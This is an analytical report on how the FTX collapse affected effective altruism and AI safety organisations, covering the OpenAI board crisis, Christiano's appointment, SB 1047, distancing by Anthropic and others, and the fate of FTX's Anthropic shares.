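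Horizon survived the criticism. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommends the organisation to donors and reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. But opponents still found the story useful, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later repeated Stretton's complaint for conservative readers.

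### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned in less than five days. The company's founders had set it up as a non-profit whose board was supposed to put humanity's safety ahead of commercial success. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) describes many of OpenAI's safety staff as early followers of effective altruism. Two of the directors who voted against Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. McCauley sat with MacAskill on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

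People with money at stake quickly blamed effective altruism for Altman's dismissal. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed free doctors and tutors for everyone. Chris Lehane, who advised Altman during the crisis, called the dismissal a coup by rogue effective altruists.

*OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) explicitly linked OpenAI's crisis to FTX. Roberts, Fortune's cryptocurrency editor, observed that for the second November in a row, a celebrated start-up founded by a man named Sam had imploded. He treated the names as a coincidence but thought the shared link to effective altruism was notable, and he predicted that the movement would become even less popular. He also quoted Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, who wrote that if this was an effective altruist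 coup, the board had "just torched $80B of value". Armstrong had competed with FTX, but his remark was about the money OpenAI's investors stood to lose.

The vote count weakens the theory of a coup. The board had six members, so Toner and McCauley needed two more votes for a majority. One came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Roberts could not establish whether he had any connection to effective altruism. The other came from Adam D'Angelo, who was also a director of Moskovitz's software company, Asana, but that is poor evidence that he shared Moskovitz's philosophy.

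The directors gave a different reason for their decision. *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* quotes a memo in which all four wrote that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined the board. Toner later said the decision concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of messages and documents accusing Altman of misleading executives and directors, including about safety procedures. The public did not know this at the time. The board's announcement had said only that Altman was not consistently candid, which made other explanations plausible.

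OpenAI's response suggests that the effective altruist label had become a liability. A spokesman said that none of the directors were effective altruists, and companies do not usually deny that their directors belong to a respected charitable movement. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* disputed the spokesman's claim by listing Toner's and McCauley's positions in the movement's organisations. Platformer traced the fall in the movement's reputation to Bankman-Fried the previous year.

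Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on OpenAI's board. This was the most serious loss of influence in any of the four disputes, but FTX probably had little to do with it. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave with Altman. They also had a financial reason to want him back, since an investor had suspended a plan to buy their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. A board with no ties to effective altruism would have faced the same revolt, though the press might have treated it more sympathetically. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped fund both effective altruism and Alameda, concluded that the world should not rely on voluntary arrangements of this kind to keep AI companies safe.

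### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 the American institute was preparing to hire Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute's parent agency, had threatened to resign. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

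The evidence for a revolt was thin. VentureBeat relied on two anonymous sources and did not make clear whether either worked at NIST. No staff member publicly confirmed the threat, and no resignation over the appointment became public in the following weeks.

The article mentioned Bankman-Fried only in a parenthesis, as the "jailbird" who had made effective altruism famous. Christiano had a more direct connection to FTX, because ARC had accepted an FTX grant. Critics who wanted to use the fraud against him could have asked about the grant. ARC's early promise to return the money may have deterred them, but it is more likely that they cared about something else.

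Critics of Christiano's appointment cared mostly about his views on extinction. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought a standards agency should not study doomsday scenarios at all, and that his appointment followed from that mistake. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, an opinion piece, claimed he thought AI was as likely as not to wipe out humanity. His published estimates were lower. He gave a 20% probability that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that period, which includes outcomes where people survive.

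According to the same opinion piece, many people avoided calling themselves effective altruists because of the movement's funding links to Bankman-Fried. If the label alone reminded readers of the fraud, a critic could benefit from the association without naming FTX, which makes it harder to measure FTX's effect by counting mentions. Critics probably did benefit in this way to some extent, particularly among readers who knew nothing else about the movement. But Bender and a group of other critics had rejected the AI safety agenda before FTX failed, so the fraud cannot explain their objections.

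Christiano did not reply to VentureBeat before it published, but others defended him. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called him "extremely qualified" to test whether AI models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Kaushik also said he understood NIST scientists' unease, because the agency was used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks. He thought Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, should reconsider the appointment if it would really drive away the agency's best people.

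Raimondo went ahead with the appointment in April. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano head of AI safety, responsible for testing advanced models for abilities that might threaten national security.

In December 2023, Democrats and Republicans on the House Science Committee had raised a different objection to the institute. They wrote to NIST to criticise its plans to award research grants without announcing a competition, and RAND was a possible recipient. Their complaint was about transparency and favouritism, and it would have applied equally to a think tank with no connection to effective altruism.

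The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026), and Christiano kept working there. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He had much the same worries as Toner and McCauley, who had left the board less than three years earlier, and his research group had once taken money from FTX.

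### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It could also have made developers liable if other people used their models to cause severe harm. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill and helped draft it. The FTX estate had gone to court over FTX's payments to the centre only months before state senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, so it should have been especially vulnerable if FTX's money could discredit a policy.

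One opponent of the bill cited the connection repeatedly. *Block SB 1047*, published in the newsletter From the New World, warned that California might fall under the control of an extreme ideology whose funders included "convicted FTX founder" Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz. The newsletter's author, a member of Alliance for the Future, which also opposed the bill, again named Bankman-Fried as a backer of AI safety in a Reason magazine article quoted in *The Past and Future of AI Safety*. The link was real but out of date, since FTX had stopped paying the centre in September 2022, well before anyone drafted the bill.

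Other opponents attacked effective altruism without mentioning the fraud. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things", according to Fortune (2024). Dean Ball made the longest attack of this kind in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He traced nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy to the centre and described the movement as a "doomer echo chamber" whose members wanted power over AI development. He also pointed out that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that might sell compliance services if the bill passed.

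Ball did not mention FTX, even though he was writing about who had funded the centre and had reason to make its funding look bad. He may have thought that a donor in prison was less alarming than one who could still give money. The conflict of interest he described was more relevant to the bill than an old grant, and Hendrycks took it seriously enough to announce that he would give up his stake in the company.

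Most of the opposition concerned the bill's contents. Google, Meta and OpenAI argued that it would regulate how companies develop models instead of the harm people do with them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). OpenAI added that national security was a matter for the federal government. Many critics feared for open models, which anyone can download and modify, because their developers cannot control what happens to them after release. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, told KQED that regulating hypothetical risks instead of actual applications would not make AI safer.

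Opponents also warned of the cost to small businesses. Supporters replied that the $100 million threshold would exempt almost all start-ups, as Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported. This was a good answer on direct costs, but it did not address start-ups that built their products on large companies' open models and might lose access to them.

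Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, objected that the bill had little evidence behind it, used arbitrary thresholds, would harm open models and belonged at the federal level. From the New World quoted these objections and then claimed she had implied that the bill served "unscientific Doomer billionaires". Nothing in the quoted passage was about donors, so the newsletter was attributing its own complaint to her.

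Ball claimed that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism opposed the bill. But Hinton and Bengio supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk's company xAI, which Hendrycks advised. Anthropic came to favour the bill after it was amended, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*. Wiener called the bill "light-touch". He also described its opponents as merely the loudest voices, which was unfair to the hundreds of academics who had signed letters against it.

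The companies' behaviour is the best evidence that FTX did not cause the division. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed the centre's statement in May 2023, but a year later OpenAI and Google opposed the centre's bill. FTX had collapsed before both events, so it cannot easily explain why the companies supported the statement but not the bill. The bill would have exposed them to lawsuits, whereas signing the statement had no downside for them.

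The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He mentioned neither FTX nor effective altruism. According to From the New World, he had signed 17 other AI bills that month. Its coverage of the veto again linked the centre to Bankman-Fried.

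A governor does not have to give all his reasons, and the attacks on effective altruism may have made the veto slightly easier. But opposition from Google, Meta, OpenAI and senior members of his own party, including Nancy Pelosi, would have been reason enough for most governors. The Center for AI Safety continued to grow. In June 2026, its *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced a new institute, led by a former adviser to the secretary of defense, to connect AI developers with American national security agencies.

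## How AI safety organisations distanced themselves, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and other organisations denied a link to effective altruism. Between 2023 and 2026, several organisations that had grown out of the movement, or had drawn money and staff from it, made the connection less visible. Some of their leaders denied belonging to it, and others changed their organisation's name, legal structure, mission or website.

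| Form of distancing | Example | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping names from public material | 80,000 Hours, February 2023 | None known |
| Denying membership | Dario Amodei in July 2023 and Daniela Amodei in March 2025, both of Anthropic | They did not identify with the label |
| Separating legally | The projects of Effective Ventures, from December 2023 | Legal and financial risk |
| Changing the mission | 80,000 Hours, March 2025 | Very powerful AI might arrive by 2030 |
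| Changing the name | Open Philanthropy, November 2025 | It now worked with many donors |

Organisations also change their names and missions for ordinary reasons, so a change made after the collapse is better evidence of FTX's influence if it removed a reminder of Bankman-Fried. Few of these changes clearly removed one.

### What Anthropic's leaders said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a New York Times podcast in July 2023 that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the remark. FTX had been bankrupt for eight months by then, and its managers still held the Anthropic shares that Bankman-Fried had bought.

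Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in March 2025 that she was not the expert on effective altruism and did not "identify with that terminology", which she thought was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps develop the "constitution" for Anthropic's Claude models, told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization".

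Both women had close personal ties to the movement. Askell had once been married to MacAskill, and Daniela Amodei was married to Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and formerly worked at Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January to help with its safety strategy. The company had not announced the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile. He had been there for about two months when his wife told Wired that the term was outdated.

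Dario Amodei's involvement began earlier. In November 2026, a New York Times investigation described by Shultz traced it to 2008, when he became involved with GiveWell. In 2010 he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group preventing tuberculosis in adults or one vaccinating children in Africa. He leaned towards the first because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. At a ratio of 2.5, vaccines would be the better choice only if they saved more than 2.5 infants for every adult the other group could save with the same money. He later changed his mind about the choice, but few people outside effective altruism would have approached it this way.

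The Times also reported that other future founders of Anthropic showed a strong interest in effective altruism when they shared a house in San Francisco. The website for Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding to Karnofsky described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism".

The ties to effective altruism continued after the founders started Anthropic. *NY Times feature on Anthropic*, a forum post, quotes an earlier New York Times profile whose reporter saw staff wearing effective altruism conference merchandise and found the links between the company and the movement hard to keep track of. At the time of the Wired interview, Zach Robinson, the head of CEA, was one of three members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission.

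### Whether the denials were misleading

Shultz, a critic of effective altruism, thought the Amodeis were smart to keep away from the movement because Bankman-Fried had made it look like a sham, but he did not believe them. He noted that Anthropic encourages new employees to commit some of their shares to charity. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the seven co-founders have also said they will give away 80% of their own shares. Large pledges are weak evidence of effective altruism, since plenty of billionaires who are not effective altruists have made them. The wedding website is better evidence because it used the movement's name.

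The other reading is that people can share a movement's ideas without belonging to it, as Daniela Amodei argued in a later interview with TIME. She compared effective altruism to a political ideology that some people partly agree with although they have no political affiliation. The forum user anormative thought this was a notable change from her comments to Wired. Others in the discussion disagreed. One saw better public relations but no change in Anthropic's position. Another thought that ridicule after the Wired interview had made the earlier description impossible to maintain, but also that the new one was more accurate.

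This defence has some merit. Effective altruism has no leader and no membership list to resign from, and someone who was excited about it in 2017 may sincerely have lost enthusiasm by 2025. Dario Amodei wrote his blog post before most people had heard the movement's name, so it shows how he thought about charity, not what he called himself. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics are also effective altruists, who think a company worried about dangerous AI should not be racing to build it. An Anthropic executive might reasonably not want to answer for a movement that includes them.

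Dario Amodei's remark in 2023 was fair because he rejected the effective altruist label and admitted his sympathy with the movement in the same answer. The comparison with political ideology was also fair. The Wired interview was misleading. Daniela Amodei was entitled to say that she did not identify with the term, but the term was hardly outdated when the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on Anthropic's trust. Askell's answer was literally true, since she acknowledged that effective altruists worked at the company, but she played down how many of its ties came through the movement.

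FTX's role in this distancing is harder to establish. According to TIME's article, as quoted in the discussion of anormative's post, the Amodeis had never publicly embraced the effective altruist label, which drew heavy criticism after Bankman-Fried's fraud. If they had always avoided it, FTX cannot be the only reason they did so in 2023. By 2025 many technology investors also blamed effective altruists for Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, which gave an AI company that needed investors another reason to avoid the label. FTX probably made the denials firmer, particularly because Bankman-Fried had been one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, but the Amodeis might have kept some distance without it.

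### 80,000 Hours removes some names and changes its focus

Until February 2023, the footer of the 80,000 Hours website described the organisation as affiliated with two Oxford University research centres, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. By 21 February, the footer instead described 80,000 Hours as part of Effective Ventures, and references to the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can had also gone, according to a forum discussion started by barkbellowroar.

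The simplest explanation for the new footer is that someone wanted it to describe the legal structure correctly, since Effective Ventures was vetting its projects' public statements that winter. The date also fits an attempt to escape the scandal, but the new wording kept the name of Effective Ventures and removed the others. Effective Ventures was the charity that had received FTX's money, was under a regulator's inquiry and had trustees who had worked for the Future Fund, so anyone trying to hide a connection to Bankman-Fried would have had more reason to remove its name than the others. A separate scandal at the Future of Humanity Institute in January might explain why its name was removed, but not why the others were.

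A much larger change came in March 2025, when the break-up of Effective Ventures was well under way. 80,000 Hours announced that its new work would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) argued that AI companies might plausibly build AGI within the next decade, that the risks were significant, and that few people were working on them. The EA Forum version gave a nearer date, 2030. About four-fifths of new podcasts and articles would concern AGI, while older material on other causes would stay online.

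These reasons are believable, and none of them involves FTX. 80,000 Hours had been steering people towards AI safety for years, and AI had improved enormously since 2022. Warning about AGI was also not an obvious choice for an organisation that mainly wanted to look respectable, because critics were already calling its allies doomsayers for doing so.

The change may even have made 80,000 Hours less evasive. Some people had come to its website for general career advice and found that the staff thought AI mattered more than almost anything else. Jess Binksmith, who replied to readers on behalf of 80,000 Hours, hoped an explicit focus would make its views on the most pressing problems clearer. The organisation did not claim to have abandoned the values of effective altruism, and Binksmith referred readers to what the announcement said about them.

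80,000 Hours had not meant to distance itself from effective altruism, but its shift to AI affected the movement in much the same way. Its website had been many people's first contact with effective altruist ideas. In 2026, a newcomer could read its advice, train in AI safety and find a job without ever thinking of herself as an effective altruist. Some members of the movement regretted this, and one young newcomer complained that a general introduction to doing good had become an AI organisation without much consultation.

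### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It had long spent mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money, so outsiders tended to equate it with the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. This became a problem once it wanted to advise other donors.

Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives two further reasons. People often confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations, including OpenAI. The word "open" had also become less accurate. In 2014 it referred partly to the organisation's unusual transparency. At the time, staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with an expert, but they stopped as the organisation grew. The leaders debated a new name in February 2025 and decided to keep the old one unless they found one they loved. They then hired a naming agency, which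 suggested "Coefficient", after the number that multiplies another quantity in algebra.

The figures support the main reason for the change of name. In an essay on the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy gave the same total, over $300 million, and added that most of it had gone to global health. When it changed its name, the organisation also turned its programmes into funds that outside donors could join.

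Open Philanthropy's change of name would have been a slow and not very useful way to distance itself from FTX. It came three years after the collapse, and the old name mentioned neither effective altruism nor Bankman-Fried. Journalists could connect the organisation to the movement just as easily under the new name, by adding "formerly Open Philanthropy".

Neither announcement mentions effective altruism, although the Chronicle listed the movement's community among the causes that Open Philanthropy had funded. In the essay, the chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains that the organisation compares causes by their importance, their neglectedness and how much difference money can make, criteria that effective altruists have used for years. Berger did claim credit for AI safety, writing that his organisation had "jumpstarted" the field from 2015.

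Coefficient Giving may have left out the term "effective altruism" because it thought the term would mean little to new donors or put them off. Berger wanted to attract people who could give more than $250,000 a year, and some of them would surely hesitate over a movement whose most famous donor was in prison. The omission is therefore better evidence of distancing than the new name, though the organisation has never said that FTX was the reason. Leaving the term out did no obvious harm, since nobody had to deny anything and anyone who read the essay could see that the method was the same.

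### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024, seventeen months after FTX went bankrupt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded it in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) had persuaded many people to take the dangers of AI seriously. A university that wanted to end an embarrassing connection to Bankman-Fried would have had an obvious reason to close FHI. The institute shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and in the summer of 2022 some of its staff travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters and Bankman-Fried was planning his donations, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

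The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed its closure on the university's administration. Its closing statement described "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which from 2020 stopped it from hiring staff or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, who had worked at FHI since 2006, wrote in the institute's final report of a "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", as quoted by the Oxford Times.

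Oxford said publicly only that it regularly reviewed how best to structure its research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. Bostrom told Ough that the reason he was given was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

The quarrel between FHI and the faculty long predated the FTX scandal. FHI wanted to hire quickly and work with companies, while the faculty valued papers in philosophy journals and expected people to follow its procedures. FHI's staff invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant into their account. The faculty found them careless and uncooperative, and in one case had to pay the bills for a visitor's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. FHI then asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, which was badly received.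 In August 2021 a senior researcher resigned with a letter criticising Bostrom's management, and the letter reached the faculty. By June 2022, when FTX still appeared to be thriving, the number of staff had fallen back to its 2017 level.

FHI also had its own scandal. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him, and in August it concluded that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. He later asked whether the email had contributed to FHI's closure and was told that it had not. A university has reasons to say this even if it is untrue, and the email embarrassed Oxford more directly than FTX's fraud did.

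Ough wrote that Bankman-Fried's deceit had damaged the reputation of FHI along with the rest of the movement. He may well be right, but he reported no official who mentioned FTX and no decision that depended on it. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in the same faculty, had at least as strong a link to Bankman-Fried, because MacAskill, who had advised the Future Fund, had worked there. Ough noted in his November 2024 article that it had nonetheless survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and he thought it was less eccentric than FHI and easier for academics to understand.

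The FTX collapse may still have made FHI harder to rescue. Its staff discussed moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford altogether, and both plans might have been easier with a rich patron and a better reputation. But this is speculation, and the hiring freeze had begun two years before the fraud came to light. FHI should not be counted among the institutions that FTX destroyed. It also did not try to distance itself from effective altruism, which its closing statement includes among the ideas it had helped to develop.

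### The Centre for Effective Altruism keeps its name

CEA could not drop the effective altruism label without renaming itself, its conferences and its forum, and it has chosen to defend the name instead. Robinson, who had moved from Effective Ventures to run CEA, gave his reasons in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. The movement was under attack from the Trump administration. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a hostile memo was circulating there. Robinson saw the attention as a chance to open up rather than retreat. He thought the movement's ideas were strange enough that people could misunderstand them in good faith, and that the movement could explain them better.

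In 2023, AI safety groups worried about their ties to effective altruism because of the FTX fraud. By late 2026, the head of effective altruism's central organisation was telling reporters that AI safety was getting the most emphasis, but that it would be false to treat it as the whole of effective altruism, because global health had received much more money for many years.

The best argument for keeping the name "effective altruism" is that avoiding it makes its reputation worse. If every successful organisation with roots in the movement stops mentioning them, the public hears about effective altruism mainly in connection with Bankman-Fried, and the next organisation has more reason to avoid the name. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they harm those who still use the name. Several members of the movement made this complaint about Anthropic, which had benefited from effective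 altruist staff, investors and ideas.

That is a good reason for effective altruists to speak up, but a weaker one for people in AI safety generally. A policy group that needs votes from both parties in Congress may employ people who have never cared about effective altruism. It has no duty to defend views on animal welfare or charity that it does not hold, but it should not deny ties that exist.

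### Whether distancing worked

Distancing did not stop hostile critics from making the connection. In February 2026, after the Wall Street Journal profiled Askell, Orlowski (2026) wrote in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* that the fallout had exposed an influence that had been "kept well hidden". The White House memo named both Amodeis among the people who had built the movement's network. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, an article about its new billionaires was headlined *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026). On 5 December Fortune published the commentary *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026), filed it under Anthropic and illustrated it with a photograph of Bankman-Fried.

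These writers were looking for a connection, so they were likely to find one. People who no longer associate Anthropic with effective altruism do not write articles about the connection, so the coverage may understate how well distancing worked. Nobody seems to have measured what customers or the general public thought of the denials. The denials were of some use with the press, since Curi and Caputo quoted them as Anthropic's side of the story.

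A franker answer would have served the same purpose and been harder to attack. Anyone could compare the Wired interview with the wedding website and the GiveWell post, which were both public, and the interview makes Orlowski's claim of a hidden influence more persuasive. News coverage also did not always preserve careful wording. Dario Amodei had admitted his sympathy in 2023, but eNCA wrote in a photo caption that he "now denies any link".

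Distancing most clearly damaged trust among people who already knew the history. One effective altruist wrote that the Wired interview made him trust Anthropic less to be honest when the stakes were higher. An Anthropic employee who identified with the movement thought the quotations gave a misleading picture of the company and wished it were less evasive about its ties to effective altruism. Neither complained about Bankman-Fried's money. They are only two people, but Anthropic had long recruited from their community.

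## FTX's Anthropic shares and the wealth that followed, 2021 to 2026

Bankman-Fried had been one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, which the company's leaders could not deny even if they denied being effective altruists. He had bought his shares with $500 million that prosecutors traced to FTX's customers. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, neither he nor the customers owned the shares, which were then worth about $43 billion.

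### Purchase and dilution

In October 2021 Anthropic had about 40 employees and had not yet released Claude. Bankman-Fried and Dario Amodei moved in the same technology circles and were both concerned about powerful AI, and mutual acquaintances put them in touch soon after Amodei left OpenAI, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Bankman-Fried invested through an arm of Alameda.

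Bankman-Fried's $500 million was most of a $580 million funding round. The other investors included Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh and Jaan Tallinn, according to Anthropic's announcement, which is quoted in *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?*, a forum post written after the collapse. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history", 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $124 million in May 2021, in a round that Tallinn led and Moskovitz joined. Bankman-Fried had therefore supplied 71% of Anthropic's first $704 million.

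Cryptonewz (2024) reported that FTX's Anthropic shares carried no voting rights, so they gave Sam Bankman-Fried very little control over the company, and later owners could not have used them to run it.

Bankman-Fried's 44,539,240 shares made up about 13.5% of Anthropic when he bought them. By January 2024, Anthropic had issued new shares to later investors, raising the total from roughly 330 million to 570 million. FTX still held the same number of shares, so its stake was diluted to 7.84%, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet. The dilution did FTX no harm overall, because the price of a share rose from about $11 to $30 over the same period. Reports that $500 million bought 8% of Anthropic combine the original purchase price with the 2024 percentage.

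### The sales of 2024

The managers of the bankrupt FTX first tried to sell the shares in 2023, but the sale fell through that June. In February 2024 they asked the Delaware bankruptcy court for permission to try again, by auction or private sale. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* reported that they kept their target price secret because publishing it might discourage higher offers. The court approved the procedure on 29 February, and the estate signed an agreement with a group of buyers on 22 March.

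Anthropic had some say over who bought FTX's shares in the company. Dario and Daniela Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks but had the right to vet investors, and they told the bankers not to sell to Saudi Arabia, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*. The reported reason was national security. The largest buyer was ATIC, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, which paid $500 million.

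The estate's first sale raised $884 million, and a second, about two months later, raised $452 million. The total was $1.336 billion, an average of $30 for each of the 44.5 million shares and $836 million more than Bankman-Fried paid.

Alameda's investment arm had been renamed Clifton Bay Investments. In its *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), filed in court, the buyers agreed to take the shares "with all faults" and accepted that the seller might know things about Anthropic that they did not. The seller acknowledged that the price was "reasonably equivalent value", a phrase also used in fraudulent transfer law. This wording made it harder for the estate to argue later that the buyers had paid too little.

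### What the shares became worth

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and closed that day at $97.17. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) valued FTX's former holding at $43.28 billion, 32 times what the estate had received for it. Dividing that value by the closing price gives 445 million shares, ten times as many as FTX had owned.

The difference comes from a stock split. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic replaced each ordinary share with ten, according to a company statement reported in Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). A split changes the number of shares and the price of each one, but not the value of a holding. The table uses pre-split shares throughout, so each price from 2026 is ten times the published one.

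| Date | Price of one original share | Value of FTX's 44.5 million shares | Share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, October 2021 | $11.23 | $500 million | About 13.5% |
| Sales, 2024 | $30 | $1.34 billion | 7.84% |
| Offer price, November 2026 | $830 | $37 billion | About 2.5% |
| First day's close, November 2026 | $971.70 | $43.3 billion | About 2.5% |

The last percentage is an estimate. Grigera Naón reported that a price of $78 would value Anthropic at up to roughly $1.4 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares, and 445 million shares is 2.5% of that. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gives a figure that is far too high because it applies the 2024 stake of 7.84% to a valuation of $1.5 trillion without adjusting for the shares Anthropic issued in between.

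The popular claim that Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job, spent $1.34 billion on the shares is also wrong, because that is what all the buyers paid together. Fortune reported that figure, and that the firm stood to make about $35 billion, in an article that also names the Ford Foundation and a fund linked to Abu Dhabi as buyers. Huxiu gives Jane Street's purchase in the first sale as $100 million. At $30 a share, that bought 3.3 million shares, which were worth about $3.2 billion at the first day's close. Even if Jane Street had bought everything in the second sale as well, it would have spent only $552 million in total.

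### Why a profit does not undo the fraud

Anthropic's value was already rising when Bankman-Fried went on trial in October 2023. His lawyers wanted to use the investment as evidence of his good judgement, according to Huxiu, and prosecutors asked the judge to keep Anthropic's valuation out of the trial. Before his sentencing, a lawyer for the estate told the court that customers would probably get all their money back, as Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) reported. Bankman-Fried cited this when he asked for a sentence far shorter than the 40 to 50 years that prosecutors recommended.

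A court can reasonably consider repayment when sentencing, because it leaves victims better off. But repayment does not change Sam Bankman-Fried's offence, which was to take money that customers had left with FTX for safekeeping or trading and spend it on something else. The customers had not agreed to invest in an AI start-up, and spending their money on one would have been just as dishonest if the start-up had failed.

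Customers also bore the risk of FTX's investment in Anthropic without sharing in the gains. If Anthropic had gone bankrupt, there would have been $500 million less to repay them, but when it succeeded they were still owed only the value of their accounts in November 2022. Someone with one bitcoin on the exchange had a claim for roughly $17,000, although a bitcoin cost more than $60,000 by March 2024, so for many customers being "repaid in full" meant getting back much less than the phrase suggests.

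Judging Bankman-Fried by his best investment is also misleading. The $1.34 billion from the Anthropic shares covered only about 17% of the $8 billion missing from customers' accounts. At the November 2026 price, the shares would have covered the shortfall more than five times over, but customers wanted their money four years earlier, the week FTX collapsed.

### Whether the estate sold too early

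In a New York Times interview published three days before the flotation, Bankman-Fried criticised the bankruptcy managers for selling the shares. With hindsight he is right about the price, because the estate gave up almost $42 billion by selling when it did, more than anyone had lost in the fraud.

The managers had good reasons to sell at the time. Unchained reported that they wanted to take advantage of the enthusiasm for AI and avoid further dilution if Anthropic raised more money. They had an offer of more than two and a half times what FTX had paid, for shares they could not sell on a stock exchange. They also needed cash. According to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, the sale was part of the reason they expected to repay customers in full.

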